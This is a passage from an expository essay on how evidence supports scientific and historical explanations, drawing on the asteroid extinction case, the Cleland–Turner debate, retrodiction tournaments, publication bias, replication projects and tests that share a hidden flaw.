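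Schindler replies that scientists' attitudes are relevant because scientists are the ones who have to weigh the evidence. That is a good reason to listen to them, but it doesn't show that they weigh it correctly. Scerri and Worrall face a similar difficulty. They expect the judgments of real experts to match their account of how evidence should count, and they attribute the wider excitement about predictions to psychology. This works only if they can identify the experts without checking who agrees with their account.

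It would help to know whether theories that scientists accepted mainly for their predictions have held up better than theories they accepted mainly for explaining known facts. We can't make that comparison from the three famous cases. Each theory had both kinds of success, and philosophers picked the cases because the predictions came true.

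## How can an explanation of past events earn trust when nothing can be rerun?

According to Einstein's theory, light bends near any massive body. This is a *regularity*, something that happens whenever the conditions are right, so astronomers who distrusted the 1919 eclipse photographs could take better ones at the next eclipse. The claim that an asteroid killed the dinosaurs concerns a single event some 66 million years ago that nobody can observe or repeat.

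A physicist who heats a metal bar and sees no expansion can check the thermometer, change one condition at a time and heat the bar again. Someone who studies a single past event can only look for more traces of it, which time has usually damaged.

Researchers who study the past still rely on regularities. They date rocks by the steady decay of radioactive atoms, and archaeologists have studied how the marks dogs leave on bones differ from those left by stone tools. The philosopher Carol Cleland (2011), in *Prediction and Explanation in Historical Natural Science*, regards such regularities as tools borrowed or made by historical scientists, whose real aim is to establish what happened on a particular occasion. But some research on the past aims to establish a regularity itself. The philosopher Derek Turner (2013), in *Historical geology*, gives the example of the "Lilliput effect", the tendency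 of animals to be smaller just after a mass extinction than before it, which no single fossil could establish.

### Why a story told afterwards is cheap

Anyone who knows how something ended can usually tell a story that leads there. If a historian could have explained a Confederate victory in the American Civil War just as convincingly as the actual defeat, then the explanation of the defeat is better evidence of the historian's skill than of the defeat's causes. Cleland notes that narratives about the distant past always contain some invention, because so many of the events in between are unknown. Without independent evidence, she says, such a narrative is little more than a "just-so story".

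*Hindsight bias* makes these stories seem better than they are, and historians are probably prone to it. *Predicting the Past* (Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2025) defines the bias as the common tendency to believe, wrongly, that one had guessed how events would unfold. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some of them how it had ended and asked everyone how likely each possible ending had been. Those who had been told an ending rated it more likely than the others did, even when they were supposed to answer as if they didn't know it.

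Someone who knows that the Soviet Union collapsed will tend to overestimate how strongly their theory of politics would have led them to expect it, which inflates the likelihood they use in Bayes' rule. The forum post *Retrospective forecasting* recommends estimating an event's probability from what people could have known beforehand. To judge the Confederacy's chances on the eve of the Battle of Gettysburg in 1863, for example, we can use everything we now understand about wars, but nothing about this one that came to light after the battle began. The post mentions one outside check, the price of Confederate bonds in Amsterdam, which reflected how likely investors thought the Confederacy was to survive and pay its debts. But the person making the estimate still knows who won, and the post acknowledges that this knowledge can slip into the model. Testing the theory on evidence that nobody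 has seen yet protects better against hindsight.

### Looking for a smoking gun

Cleland describes a common way of finding such evidence. Researchers notice puzzling *traces*, the present-day effects of past events, and propose several explanations for them. Then they look for a further trace, which she calls a *smoking gun*, that one explanation accounts for much better than the others do. It may be a single object or a large and varied collection, and nobody had it when they proposed the explanations.

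A smoking gun can support an explanation without proving it. Someone may later think of a rival that explains it equally well, and researchers then have to look for another trace that can decide between them. Cleland also warns that the true explanation may not be among those being considered, and that even if it is, researchers may never find the trace that would single it out.

Turner gives an example from his town in Connecticut, where a ridge of basalt formed about 200 million years ago when molten rock forced its way into cracks in the crust. The molten rock could have risen straight up along the whole ridge or spread sideways from a few places. Two geologists examined the rotation of crystals and other structures in the basalt, which recorded the direction of flow. They concluded that the molten rock had risen in a row of separate plumes and spread outward from each.

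### What killed the dinosaurs

Before 1980, paleontologists seriously considered many explanations for the extinction that killed the dinosaurs and most other species. According to Cleland, these included disease, a changing climate, volcanic eruptions, a nearby exploding star, a meteorite impact, and "evolutionary senescence", the idea that groups of species grow old and die out much as individuals do. No explanation had much more support than the rest, and most paleontologists suspected they would never know which was right.

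The geologist Walter Alvarez originally wanted to know how long it had taken to form a thin layer of clay that marks the end of the dinosaurs' age in rocks around the world. His father, the physicist Luis Alvarez, suggested measuring the clay's iridium. This metal is rare in the earth's crust because most of it sank toward the core when the planet was young. Meteorite dust brings a little down at a steady rate, so the more iridium the clay contained, the longer it should have taken to settle.

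The clay held 30 times as much iridium as the limestone on either side, far too much to have come from a steady fall of dust. Later tests found high levels at sites around the world, up to 1,000 times the normal level at some places in North America. A large asteroid could have brought that much iridium. Volcanoes could have too, because they carry material up from deep in the earth, and huge eruptions had covered at least a million square kilometers of India with lava at about the right time. An epidemic or a cooler climate would not have put iridium in the clay.

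Cleland writes that none of the other rivals could explain the iridium, but an exploding star might also have scattered iridium. The Alvarezes and their colleagues therefore looked for plutonium-244, which such an explosion should also have left, but found none.

Shocked quartz then favored the asteroid explanation over the volcanic one. In 1984 researchers reported that the clay contained mineral grains, mostly quartz, with crossing sets of parallel fractures. Quartz breaks this way only under enormous pressure, and at the time geologists knew of such grains only from meteor craters and nuclear test sites. Some volcanologists argued that violent eruptions could also produce them, but fieldwork didn't support this, and it also undercut the claim that volcanoes could have spread so much iridium around the globe.

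By then most scientists accepted that a huge object had hit the earth, but many paleontologists still doubted that it had caused the extinction. They could not tell from the fossils whether species had disappeared within a few years or over as many as 500,000 years, and some groups seemed to have been dying out well before the impact.

Gaps in the fossil record can make a sudden extinction look gradual. Suppose ten fossils of a species lie scattered at random through the 100 meters of rock below the clay that marks the asteroid impact. On average, the highest fossil will be about 9 meters below the clay (100 ÷ 11), even if the species was thriving until the day of the impact. Paleontologist Peter Ward found a gap of this size in the record of ammonites, extinct relatives of squid with coiled shells. On the coast of northern Spain, he found none in the last 10 meters below the clay and concluded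 that they had died out thousands of years before the impact. When he later searched a short way up the coast in France, he found plenty right up to the clay and none above it.

Plants showed a similar pattern. Pollen from flowering plants is abundant up to the base of the clay and then vanishes, and large numbers of fern spores appear above the clay. Ferns are among the first plants to colonize devastated land, as botanists saw after Mount St. Helens erupted in 1980. These and similar finds won over most paleontologists.

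| Find | What it counted against |
|---|---|
| Iridium in the clay worldwide | Disease, climate change and evolutionary senescence, which don't explain it |
| No plutonium-244 | A nearby exploding star |
| Shocked quartz | Volcanoes as the source of the layer |
| Ammonites and pollen right up to the clay | An extinction that was mostly over before the impact |

None of these finds strictly refuted a rival. As Cleland points out, an epidemic could have killed the dinosaurs shortly before an asteroid happened to hit. After 1980, scientists stopped discussing the disease hypothesis without declaring it false. They were right to lose interest, because the hypothesis now needed a separate asteroid to explain the iridium, and an asteroid that size could have caused a mass extinction by itself.

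Researchers later identified a buried crater of about the right age at Chicxulub, on the Yucatán coast of Mexico. Cleland argues that it was not pivotal, since most geologists were already convinced. She adds that nobody would have been surprised if the crater had never turned up, because the asteroid would more likely have hit the ocean, where the moving seafloor would almost certainly have obliterated the crater. Failing to find a crater would therefore hardly have counted against the impact. The discovery was still good evidence for it, because craters roughly 180 kilometers wide are very rare, and one of the right age would have been a remarkable coincidence if no such impact had occurred.

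*Researchers Narrow Down the Type of Meteorite that Killed the Dinosaurs* (Williams, 2026) reports that an international team has identified the asteroid as a rare type of rock from the outer solar system. Meteorites of this class contain markedly less sulfur than the types scientists had proposed before, according to *Scientists have blamed sulfur released by the Chicxulub impact* (Lagidze, 2026). The usual explanation of the long, dark "impact winter" is that sulfur in the upper atmosphere blocked sunlight. The finding doesn't rule that out, because the impact also vaporized a great deal of sulfur-rich rock under Yucatán.

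The dinosaurs may have died within hours of the asteroid impact, before the winter that followed. Riddle (2026), in *Heat-trapping asteroid dust may have incinerated the dinosaurs within hours*, describes research suggesting that debris began heating the atmosphere within minutes and that fine dust trapped the heat. These findings don't weaken the case for the impact, but they open a new dispute over how it killed the dinosaurs. Researchers can barely tell one century from the next in the fossil record, so they will need another kind of evidence to determine whether the dinosaurs died within hours or over several winters.

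### Why there are usually enough traces

Cleland argues that most events leave many different traces and that a few of them are enough to show what happened, so it wasn't luck that the Alvarezes found some. Philosophers call this the *asymmetry of overdetermination*, a term from David Lewis. In Cleland's example, an explosive volcanic eruption leaves ash, broken rock, hardened lava and a large crater, and a geologist can infer the eruption from any of an enormous number of small samples of this material. This is how geologists know that a huge eruption took place at Yellowstone 2.1 million years ago.

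The future is much harder to infer than the past. Many conditions have to be right before Vesuvius erupts, for example, and volcanologists don't know all of them. Cleland (2012), in *Differences in the methodology and justification of the field sciences*, observes that the present contains records of the past but none of the future. She concludes that historical science isn't inferior to experimental science. Experimenters need laboratories partly to keep out anything that could interfere with a prediction, whereas historical scientists can use the many traces that events leave.

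The asymmetry has a basis in physics. Volcanoes never draw their ash back in, because by the second law of thermodynamics such processes run in only one direction. Ripples from a stone dropped in a pond spread outward, so one splash soon affects many places.

A rough calculation shows why a large number of traces helps. Suppose an event leaves 1,000 traces, any three of which would identify it, and each has a 1% chance of surviving and being noticed. If these chances are independent, researchers have a 99.7% chance of finding at least three.

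Cleland uses the asymmetry to justify a further rule, the *principle of the common cause*, which says that traces probably share a cause if they would be unlikely to occur together by coincidence. For example, iridium and shocked quartz occur in the same thin layer all over the world. The philosopher Elliott Sober objects that scientists should start out neutral, since separate causes often produce similar effects. Birds and bats evolved wings independently, and bread prices in Britain and sea levels in Venice may both have risen for two centuries for unrelated reasons.

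Cleland replies that two rising quantities aren't an improbable coincidence, because many things rise over time. If bread prices and sea levels had risen in exactly the same proportion, she says, scientists would look for a common cause. She grants that the rule can mislead. Paleontologists once thought that a single long extinction took place at the end of the Permian period, around 250 million years ago, and they looked for one cause. Better fossils and dates showed two extinctions about 10 million years apart. Assuming a common cause did no lasting harm in this case, but only because the later evidence was good enough to correct the mistake.

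### Can rivals stay tied for good?

The result above depends heavily on the 1% chance that each trace survives and is noticed. If that chance is only 1 in 10,000 and the event leaves the same number of traces, the chance of finding at least three falls from 99.7% to about 1 in 6,500.

Turner raised essentially this objection in work that preceded his *A second look at the colors of the dinosaurs* (2015). Natural processes destroy information about the past as well as preserving it. Sober's example is a ball that rolls down the inside of a bowl. Once it comes to rest at the bottom, we can't tell from its position where on the rim it started. Turner argued that we may therefore never be able to choose between some rival explanations of the past. Such rivals conflict, fit all the evidence found so far, and are about equally simple and good at explaining it. What we know about how traces form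 and decay also gives us some reason to think that no future evidence will favor one over the other.

In 2005 he gave dinosaur colors as an example and predicted that scientists would probably never discover them. Around the same time Jakob Vinther, then a graduate student, began to suspect that fossils might preserve melanosomes, the tiny structures that contain pigment in skin and feathers. According to The Scientist's *Debate on Dinosaur Colors Persists After 15 Years*, people thought he was "just going off on a whim", but fossils do preserve them. In living birds, the shape of a melanosome is related to the color of its pigment, and in 2010 researchers used this to conclude that *Sinosauropteryx*, a small feathered dinosaur, probably had reddish-brown stripes on its tail. Another team worked out most of the color pattern of the dinosaur *Anchiornis*, which was largely gray and black with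 a reddish crown.

Cleland took the discovery as support for her view and wrote that scientists can never rule out finding a smoking gun for any hypothesis about the past. That may be true, but it doesn't mean they should expect to find one.

Turner admits that he lost the bet "in dramatic fashion" but denies that one success settles the wider dispute. Answering a question about the past tends to raise more detailed ones. We now know roughly how some dinosaurs would have looked to us, but they could probably see ultraviolet light, so we still don't know how they looked to one another. He also thinks some bets against science remain safe, such as one that nobody will ever know exactly how many tyrannosaurs were alive just before the asteroid struck. In 2021 Charles Marshall and colleagues estimated that about 20,000 adult *Tyrannosaurus rex* lived at any one time, but the plausible range was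 1,300 to 328,000, so Turner's bet looks safe for now.

Turner considers whether he should have bet only that *existing* methods would never reveal the colors. He would have won that bet, because finding them took a new method. But it is too weak to guide research, since a scientist choosing a problem also has to guess whether anyone could invent a method to solve it. Turner concludes that general arguments can't show how much of the past is recoverable. Researchers have to find out case by case, for example by heating and compressing modern feathers to see what happens to their melanosomes.

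### Is looking for traces a kind of prediction?

Cleland and Turner also disagree about whether prediction matters much in historical science. Cleland says it rarely does. The Alvarezes came across the iridium while trying to measure how long the clay took to form, without having predicted it. Even today, she argues, nobody could deduce a layer of iridium from an asteroid impact, because the asteroid might have contained little iridium or erosion might have scattered it. Some scientists still think an impact caused the end-Permian extinction, although they have found no iridium layer from that time.

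She gives a similar account of the "snowball Earth" hypothesis, which holds that ice covered the whole planet several times more than 550 million years ago. Some geologists expected such a deep freeze to stop rain and rivers, so that no sediment would form for long periods. But a team in Oman found layers of sediment among the glacial debris. Supporters kept the hypothesis, since there might have been some open water, the ice might have come and gone, or the climate models behind the prediction might have been wrong. In a laboratory, an experimenter could test auxiliary assumptions like these one at a time, but geologists can't rerun the freeze to do so.

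Cleland also argues that seismologists can explain an earthquake in great detail afterwards without having been able to predict it. This is a reply to the philosopher Carl Hempel's older view that a complete explanation of an event would have been enough to predict it, given the right laws and starting conditions. By Hempel's standard, most historical explanations are only sketches.

Turner thinks Cleland defines prediction too narrowly. If a prediction has to follow logically from a hypothesis, historical scientists hardly ever make one. But a hypothesis can also predict a trace better than another does by making it more probable. An impact makes a layer of iridium much more likely than an epidemic does, even if it doesn't guarantee one. Cleland calls Ward's expectation about the ammonites a "vague prognostication" because he didn't say where in the world they would reach the boundary, and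 she doubts that anyone could give it even a rough probability. Turner replies that such a forecast still counts as evidence when it comes true, so we may as well call it a prediction.

Even a vague forecast can be useful, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that if ammonites survived until the impact, any given cliff has a 0.3 chance of containing them right up to the clay, since they may have been rare there or fossilized poorly. If they died out earlier, the chance is 0.02, which allows for mistakes and for fossils that shifted after burial.

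| Result at one cliff | Survived until the impact | Died out earlier | Effect on the odds of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ammonites up to the clay | 0.30 | 0.02 | multiplied by 15 |
| None near the clay | 0.70 | 0.98 | divided by 1.4 |

The failure in Spain barely lowered the odds that ammonites survived until the impact, and combined with the success in France it still leaves them about 11 times higher. The small effect of a single failure explains why Cleland can find so many failed predictions that led nobody to reject a hypothesis. The success is still substantial evidence, which supports Turner. But failures add up, and if Ward had examined 20 independent cliffs and found ammonites up to the clay at only one, the odds of survival would have fallen by a factor of about 40. A vague forecast is therefore a fair test only if researchers keep count of the places where it failed.

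The discovery of *Tiktaalik* is a good test case for this dispute. In the late 1990s, the American paleontologists Neil Shubin and Ted Daeschler wanted to find an animal partway between fish and four-legged land animals. They knew of fish with fleshy, limb-like fins from about 385 million years ago and of four-legged animals from about 365 million years ago. So they looked for exposed rock from between those dates that had formed in streams, where they thought such an animal would have lived. The Canadian Arctic had such rock, and they and their colleagues began searching there in 1999. In 2004, on Ellesmere Island, they found *Tiktaalik*, which lived about 375 million years ago. It had scales and fins like a fish, but also a neck, a flat head like a crocodile's, and fin bones that resembled a wrist.

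The team said what kind of animal to expect and chose the age and type of rock to search before anyone had seen the fossil. Cleland's definition wouldn't count this as a prediction, because nobody could have deduced that the fossil would be there, and the team didn't give up on evolution when the early expeditions failed to find it. A definition that excludes this case is too narrow to be much use in paleontology.

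Cleland could still say that *Tiktaalik* would have been just as important if a hiker had found it by chance, as she says of Ward's ammonites. She is right as far as *Tiktaalik*'s anatomy is concerned. But a planned search, unlike a chance find, lets other people see where the team looked, what they hoped to find and how often they failed.

How much the discovery of *Tiktaalik* confirmed depends on the claim. Biologists were already almost certain that land animals descend from fish, so the fossil could raise their confidence only slightly. The search was a harder test of the idea that the transition took place between 385 and 365 million years ago, and that idea may be wrong. In 2010 researchers in Poland reported footprints of four-legged animals that are more than 10 million years older than *Tiktaalik*. Some paleontologists doubt that they are footprints. If they are, four-legged animals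 were walking long before *Tiktaalik* lived, and the team found the fossil they were looking for by relying on a wrong date for the transition.

### Guessing what the archives will show

Historians have an advantage over paleontologists, because they often know that unseen evidence exists and when they will be able to read it. The British National Archives, for example, withhold many government documents for 20 years. Gill and colleagues propose that historians state in advance what such documents will show and how confident they are. This is retrodiction, and they argue that historians already do it without saying so. One historian concluded that Britain's First World War debts to the United States had effectively stopped mattering by 1940. He had no direct evidence for this, so he was in effect guessing what later records would show. Archival records on both sides of the Atlantic have since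 shown that the debts caused friction for decades, and Britain still hasn't paid them.

They describe four methods:

| Method | What the historian does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Published retrodictions | Adds specific retrodictions to an article or its appendix | Somebody else may have to test them, perhaps decades later |
| Preregistration | Publishes retrodictions, then goes to the archive or conducts the interviews | One project tests only a few claims |
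| Checking older work | Looks for retrodictions in published books and compares them with new evidence | Older claims are often vague and rarely give a degree of confidence |
| Tournaments | Answers questions about documents that only the organizers have seen | Organizers have to do a lot of work and recruit enough participants |

Gill and colleagues give an example of published retrodictions. In 2000, the political scientists Randall Schweller and William Wohlforth set out what they expected the Soviet archives to reveal about why the Soviet Union pulled back at the end of the Cold War.

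Results are more informative when historians state how confident they are in each claim. If a historian gives ten claims a credence of 0.7 each, about seven of them should be correct. If only three are, the historian's judgment is flawed, even though no single failure would have shown it.

The group favors tournaments because they have worked well for forecasting. Philip Tetlock, one of the group, ran tournaments in the 1980s and 1990s that collected nearly 30,000 forecasts from experts. Experts who explained everything with one big idea did no better than chance, while those who drew on many ideas did slightly better. Later projects found amateurs who consistently beat the experts, partly because they thought in probabilities and readily changed their minds. Nobody yet knows whether the same habits help people explain past events. Gill and colleagues suggest testing this on writers with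 a grand theory, such as the Marxist historian Eric Hobsbawm, whose admirers and critics disagree about whether Marxism sharpened or clouded his judgment. So far the group has only proposed retrodiction tournaments and reports no results from one.

They expect some historians to object that history is too unpredictable for this, or that lessons from one case won't apply to another. They reply that nobody can know until somebody tries, and that some people do forecast better than others. Historians might also object that they already revise their views when new documents appear. The group answers that such revisions are fairly rare and often go unstated, so nobody learns why the earlier guess was wrong. Historians may also fear making mistakes in public, but they already correct each other's mistakes all the time, and the group thinks colleagues shouldn't hold an honest one against anybody.

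A harder problem, to my mind the main one for anybody running a tournament, is what a correct answer would show.

A historian might correctly guess what a cabinet memo says because she knows how such memos are usually written, not because she is right about why the government acted. Documents can also mislead, since officials may leave out or disguise their real reasons. A retrodiction tests an explanation only if a rival explanation leads us to expect something else. Gill and colleagues' best answer to these problems is *adversarial collaboration*, in which historians with rival explanations agree beforehand which documents would support each one.

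### Fossils planted by the devil

Some explanations are built so that no archive or fossil could count against them. The blogger Scott Alexander (2019), in *Building Intuitions On Non-Empirical Arguments In Science*, asks why we believe that dinosaurs existed rather than that the devil buried fake fossils to mislead us. He assumes the devil is good at hiding his tracks, so both hypotheses lead us to expect the same fossils.

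Alexander rejects several easy answers to the hypothesis that the devil planted fossils to fool paleontologists. Paleontologists can predict where fossils will turn up, such as marine reptiles in places that used to be underwater, but a devil trying to fool them would put the fossils there. Nor can we dismiss the hypothesis by saying that science can't deal with hoaxes or the supernatural, since archaeologists regularly investigate hoaxes and the devil could just as well be an alien. Calling the hypothesis untestable doesn't help either, because if no test can separate it from the usual account, both are equally unscientific.

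He answers that real dinosaurs are the simpler explanation, or as he prefers to say, the more elegant one, because it requires fewer other strange things to be true. Both hypotheses give every fossil the same likelihood, so simplicity can make a difference only through the priors.

We have good reason to give a low prior probability to the hypothesis that the devil buried dinosaur fossils to mislead us. To work out what he would bury, we first have to work out what real dinosaurs would have left behind, so the hypothesis requires all of paleontology plus a deceiver. A weaker version, that the devil buried *some* misleading bones, avoids this problem but no longer leads us to expect the fossils we actually find, because he could have buried dragons or put rabbits in the oldest rocks.

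The hypothesis is untestable only because it assumes a deceiver who never makes mistakes, and human forgers do make them. In 1912 an amateur collector and a museum geologist presented Piltdown Man, a supposed human ancestor from southern England. In 1953 scientists showed that it was a modern human skull combined with an ape's jaw, and that someone had stained the bones and filed down the teeth. Scientists could expose the forgery without appealing to simplicity because the forger had left these traces.

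Simplicity can't prove that the devil didn't deceive us, and it may not persuade someone who already believes in a devil able and willing to do so, because for that person the deceiver isn't an extra assumption. Alexander also admits that he has no rigorous definition of simplicity as he means it. That is a serious problem when two explanations are about equally simple, though it hardly matters here, where one is far more extravagant than the other.

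Alexander's example of a close case is the Great Sphinx. Most archaeologists think the pharaoh Khafre built it, a respectable minority favor Khufu, and a few people outside the field credit Atlantis. If no more evidence ever turns up, Alexander thinks an Egyptologist could still reasonably give Khafre about 80%, Khufu nearly 20% and Atlantis 0.000001%. Atlantis is easy to reject on grounds of simplicity, because it would add a whole lost civilization to history. Simplicity is much less useful for choosing between two real pharaohs, both known for building on the same plateau, so the odds between them may stay at about four to one unless somebody finds an inscription.

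## How can a long record of success mislead?

In an earlier example, five successful predictions raised the credence in theory A from 0.10 to 0.96. The calculation assumed that scientists reported every test, that no single fault could affect all the tests, and that A had only one rival. If any of these assumptions is wrong, the five successes may support A much less. Even if they all hold, A may fail under untested conditions.

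### Successes that somebody selected

A swindler writes to 1,024 people about a stock. He tells half of them that it will rise next week and the other half that it will fall. The following week he writes only to the 512 people who got the correct forecast, and splits them in half again. He keeps doing this each week, and after ten weeks one person has received ten correct forecasts. The swindler then offers to sell that person the eleventh.

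Every such swindle is certain to leave one person with a perfect record, so the recipient needs to know what share of perfect records come from genuine forecasters. If there are 100 swindles for every genuine forecaster who writes to a single client, that share is 1 in 101. The recipient may mistakenly multiply the odds on real skill by 1,024, because a lone guesser would get ten predictions right only once in 1,024 tries.

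Van Maanen, in *Letters from a clairvoyant*, traces the swindle to a 1954 short story in the Canadian magazine Maclean's. The mathematician John Allen Paulos later described a version in which 32,000 letters leave 500 people with six correct forecasts. If each pays $500 for a seventh, the swindler makes $250,000. Ellenberg, in *Betting On Math*, looked for a real case and found none. The closest was a 2008 television show in which the magician Derren Brown sent horse-racing tips to thousands of people until one of them believed Brown had a perfect system.

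Ellenberg thinks investment companies do something similar within the law. A company starts many small funds in-house, opens the successful ones to the public, and quietly closes the rest. The surviving funds have excellent records, but once the public can buy them, they earn about as much as the median fund. Even if nobody cheats, a large enough group of managers will probably include one with a perfect record by luck, as with Barnes's 1,000 people guessing coin tosses.

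An analyst can do the same thing alone by trying many strategies on old prices. *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (2014) proves that a fairly small number of attempts is enough to find a strategy with impressive simulated returns, and notes that analysts rarely report how many they tried. David Bailey, one of its authors, says in Pacific Standard's *The Dangerous Mathematical Con of Hedge Funds and Financial Advisers* that trying more than 45 models on five years of daily prices will almost inevitably turn up one that seems to beat a neutral result by a standard deviation or more.

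Unpublished failures have the same effect in science. Suppose A's supporters keep testing until they have five successes and publish only those. They will publish five successes whether A or B is true, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the credence in A should stay at 0.10.

Real journals are less selective than that, but the bias can still be large. *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* cites a finding that 98% of antidepressant trials with positive results were published, compared with 48% of those with negative results. At those rates, if 50 trials of a drug succeeded and 50 failed, journals would publish about 49 of the successes and 24 of the failures, and a reader would think the drug had worked in two thirds of its trials.

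Researchers can also be selective within a single study, by trying many hypotheses on the same data and presenting the one that fits as if they had planned to test it. The infant-care study, which covered many habits and traits, showed how easily this produces a spurious link.

One safeguard is the *Registered Report*, a format in which a journal reviews a study's plan and agrees to publish the study before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 of these with 152 ordinary psychology papers that tested hypotheses. The first hypothesis succeeded in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports. Selection of positive results probably explains much of the gap, but researchers may also choose the format for hypotheses they already doubt.

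Registering a study's plan in advance may not be enough to prevent selective publication. *Preregistration in practice* compared psychology studies that had publicly registered plans with similar studies that did not. The registered studies had larger samples but no lower share of positive results. A researcher who registers a plan can still choose not to publish a disappointing study, and a journal can still reject it.

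### What the newest replication projects found

Large replication projects offer a partial check on selection, because the teams choose which claims to retest before they know the results, and then report every result. The largest recent one was part of SCORE, a program in which 865 researchers examined the credibility of the social and behavioral sciences, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, report attempts to replicate 274 positive findings from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. Their samples were large enough that the median replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as big as the original.

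A smaller project covered sports and exercise science. *Reflections on Conducting a Large Replication Project in Sports and Exercise Science* reports that teams in ten countries completed 29 replications of studies from leading journals, and that the analysis included 25 of these replications. *Estimating the Replicability of Sports and Exercise Science Research* gives the overall replication rate.

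Two other projects used the original data instead of collecting more. *Same Data, Divergent Results* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026) describes one, also part of SCORE, in which more than 450 researchers reanalyzed the data behind 100 papers in whatever way they thought best. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) summarizes the other, in which 67 teams tried to reproduce the published results of 64 recent articles in a leading psychology journal.

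| Project | What the teams did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SCORE, replication | Tested 274 claims again on other data | 55% of claims and 49% of papers replicated |
| Sports and exercise science | Repeated 25 studies | 28% replicated |
| SCORE, reanalysis | Analyzed the same data in their own way | 74% reached the original conclusion; 34% got nearly the same effect size |
| *Psychological Science* | Tried to recover the published results | 58% fully reproducible from the final dataset; 28% from the raw data |

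The reanalysis project shows how much researchers can select among results without inventing or hiding data. If reasonable people get different effect sizes from the same dataset, an author who tries several analyses can pick the most favorable one. The average effect was 0.73 on a standard scale in the original papers and 0.49 in the reanalyses.

Effects shrank in the SCORE replications too. The median correlation was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications. Selection alone can produce a drop like this. A study of 62 people needs a correlation of at least 0.25 to pass the usual test of statistical significance. If the true correlation is 0.10, only about 12% of such studies will find a significant positive link, and each of those will report a correlation at least two and a half times the true one. Tyner and colleagues say they expected some decline because they replicated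 only positive results.

A failed replication doesn't prove that the original claim was false. Tyner and colleagues defined replication success in 13 ways and got rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. In *Evaluation of replication success*, van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás (2026) found that one original study and one replication often contain too little information to decide. Depending on the method, combining the two ruled out "no effect" in 59% to 81% of the pairs. Most of these claims rest on a single study, so the figures are a poor guide to theories that many groups have tested for decades. But the figures do show that a published success, taken alone, deserves a much smaller likelihood ratio than its authors usually suggest.

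### Tests that share a flaw

In September 2011 the OPERA collaboration announced that neutrinos seemed to travel faster than light. CERN fired them 730 kilometers through the earth to a laboratory in Italy, and they appeared to arrive about 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would have. The team had timed more than 15,000 neutrinos, and it got nearly the same answer when it repeated the measurement with shorter pulses. A few months later it found a badly connected optical fiber that delayed the signal to its clock. Every measurement had used that fiber, so collecting more neutrinos could not expose the error.

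The same thing limits how far repeated tests can support a theory. Suppose there is a 0.05 chance of a hidden flaw that makes every test pass even if the theory is false. Without the flaw, a false theory passes each test with probability *q*. The probability that it passes *n* tests in a row is

$$P(n \text{ passes} \mid \text{theory false}) = 0.05 + 0.95\,q^n$$

As *n* grows, the last term shrinks toward zero but the 0.05 remains. A true theory can't pass with a probability above 1, so the likelihood ratio can never exceed 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20. With *q* = 0.3 and a true theory that always passes, the ratios are:

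| Tests passed | With no possible shared flaw | With a 0.05 chance of one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 37 | 13 |
| 5 | 412 | 19 |
| 10 | about 169,000 | 20 |

The fifth test still adds a little, but later tests add almost nothing. A theory that starts with a credence of 0.10 can't rise above 20/29, or about 0.69, however many tests it passes.

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found such a limit in cryptography, where computers need to check that large numbers are prime. One common test wrongly passes a non-prime number at most a quarter of the time, so after 64 rounds the chance of a mistake should be at most 1 in 2¹²⁸. But over a month there is a chance of about 2.6 in 10 trillion that a stray memory error changes the program so that it accepts every number. That is more than 2⁸⁰ times the theoretical chance of a mistake, and further rounds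 can't reduce it.

Unanimous results can even lower confidence. Gunn and colleagues show this with police lineups, in which witnesses try to pick out a criminal from a row of people. Based on earlier experiments, they assume that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. They also assume that 1% of lineups are so biased that each witness has a 90% chance of choosing the suspect, guilty or not. Starting from even odds, their model gives these probabilities of guilt when every witness chooses the suspect:

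| Witnesses, all in agreement | Probability of guilt |
|---|---|
| 1 | 79% |
| 3 | 94% |
| 5 | 88% |
| 10 | 59% |
| 13 | 52% |

Witnesses are unreliable, so all ten would choose a guilty suspect in a fair lineup only about once in 700 times. In a biased lineup, where each witness has a 90% chance of choosing the suspect, all ten would choose him about 35% of the time. If 1% of lineups are biased, then after ten witnesses have all chosen the same suspect, there is an 83% chance that the lineup was biased, and choices made in a biased lineup are no evidence of guilt. The 1% and the 90% are guesses, though Gunn and colleagues suspect that more than 1% of real lineups are biased. They point out that under ancient Jewish law, a court had to acquit a defendant if all its judges voted to condemn him.

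Confidence falls in this way only if the flaw produces successes more reliably than the truth would. Ten successes out of ten give little reason to doubt a theory whose predictions should succeed 99% of the time. But measurements always contain some random error, so results that match a theory too closely are suspicious. In 1936 the statistician R. A. Fisher found that Gregor Mendel's counts of pea plants were closer to the ratios his theory predicted than chance should have allowed, and scholars have argued about the reason ever since.

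The usual remedy is to vary the tests. Suppose a theory passes five tests with one kind of instrument and five with a different kind, and each kind has a 0.05 chance of a flaw. If the flaws are independent, the likelihood ratios multiply to 19.1 × 19.1, or about 365, compared with 20 for ten tests of the same kind. A credence of 0.10 in the theory would then rise to 0.98. The French physicist Jean Perrin famously argued for atoms in this way. In 1913 he listed 13 estimates of the number of molecules in a standard quantity of gas, based on phenomena as different as the jiggling of tiny grains in water, the blue of the sky and radioactive decay. They all fell between about 6 × 10²³ and 7.5 × 10²³, an agreement that no single faulty instrument could have caused.

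An easier remedy is to run a test that should come up negative. A laboratory that tests blood for a virus will also test samples of pure water, and if the water comes up positive, something is wrong with the equipment. If such a check would expose the flaw nine times out of ten, a negative result lowers the chance of a flaw from 0.05 to about 0.005 and raises the limit on the likelihood ratio from 20 to about 190.

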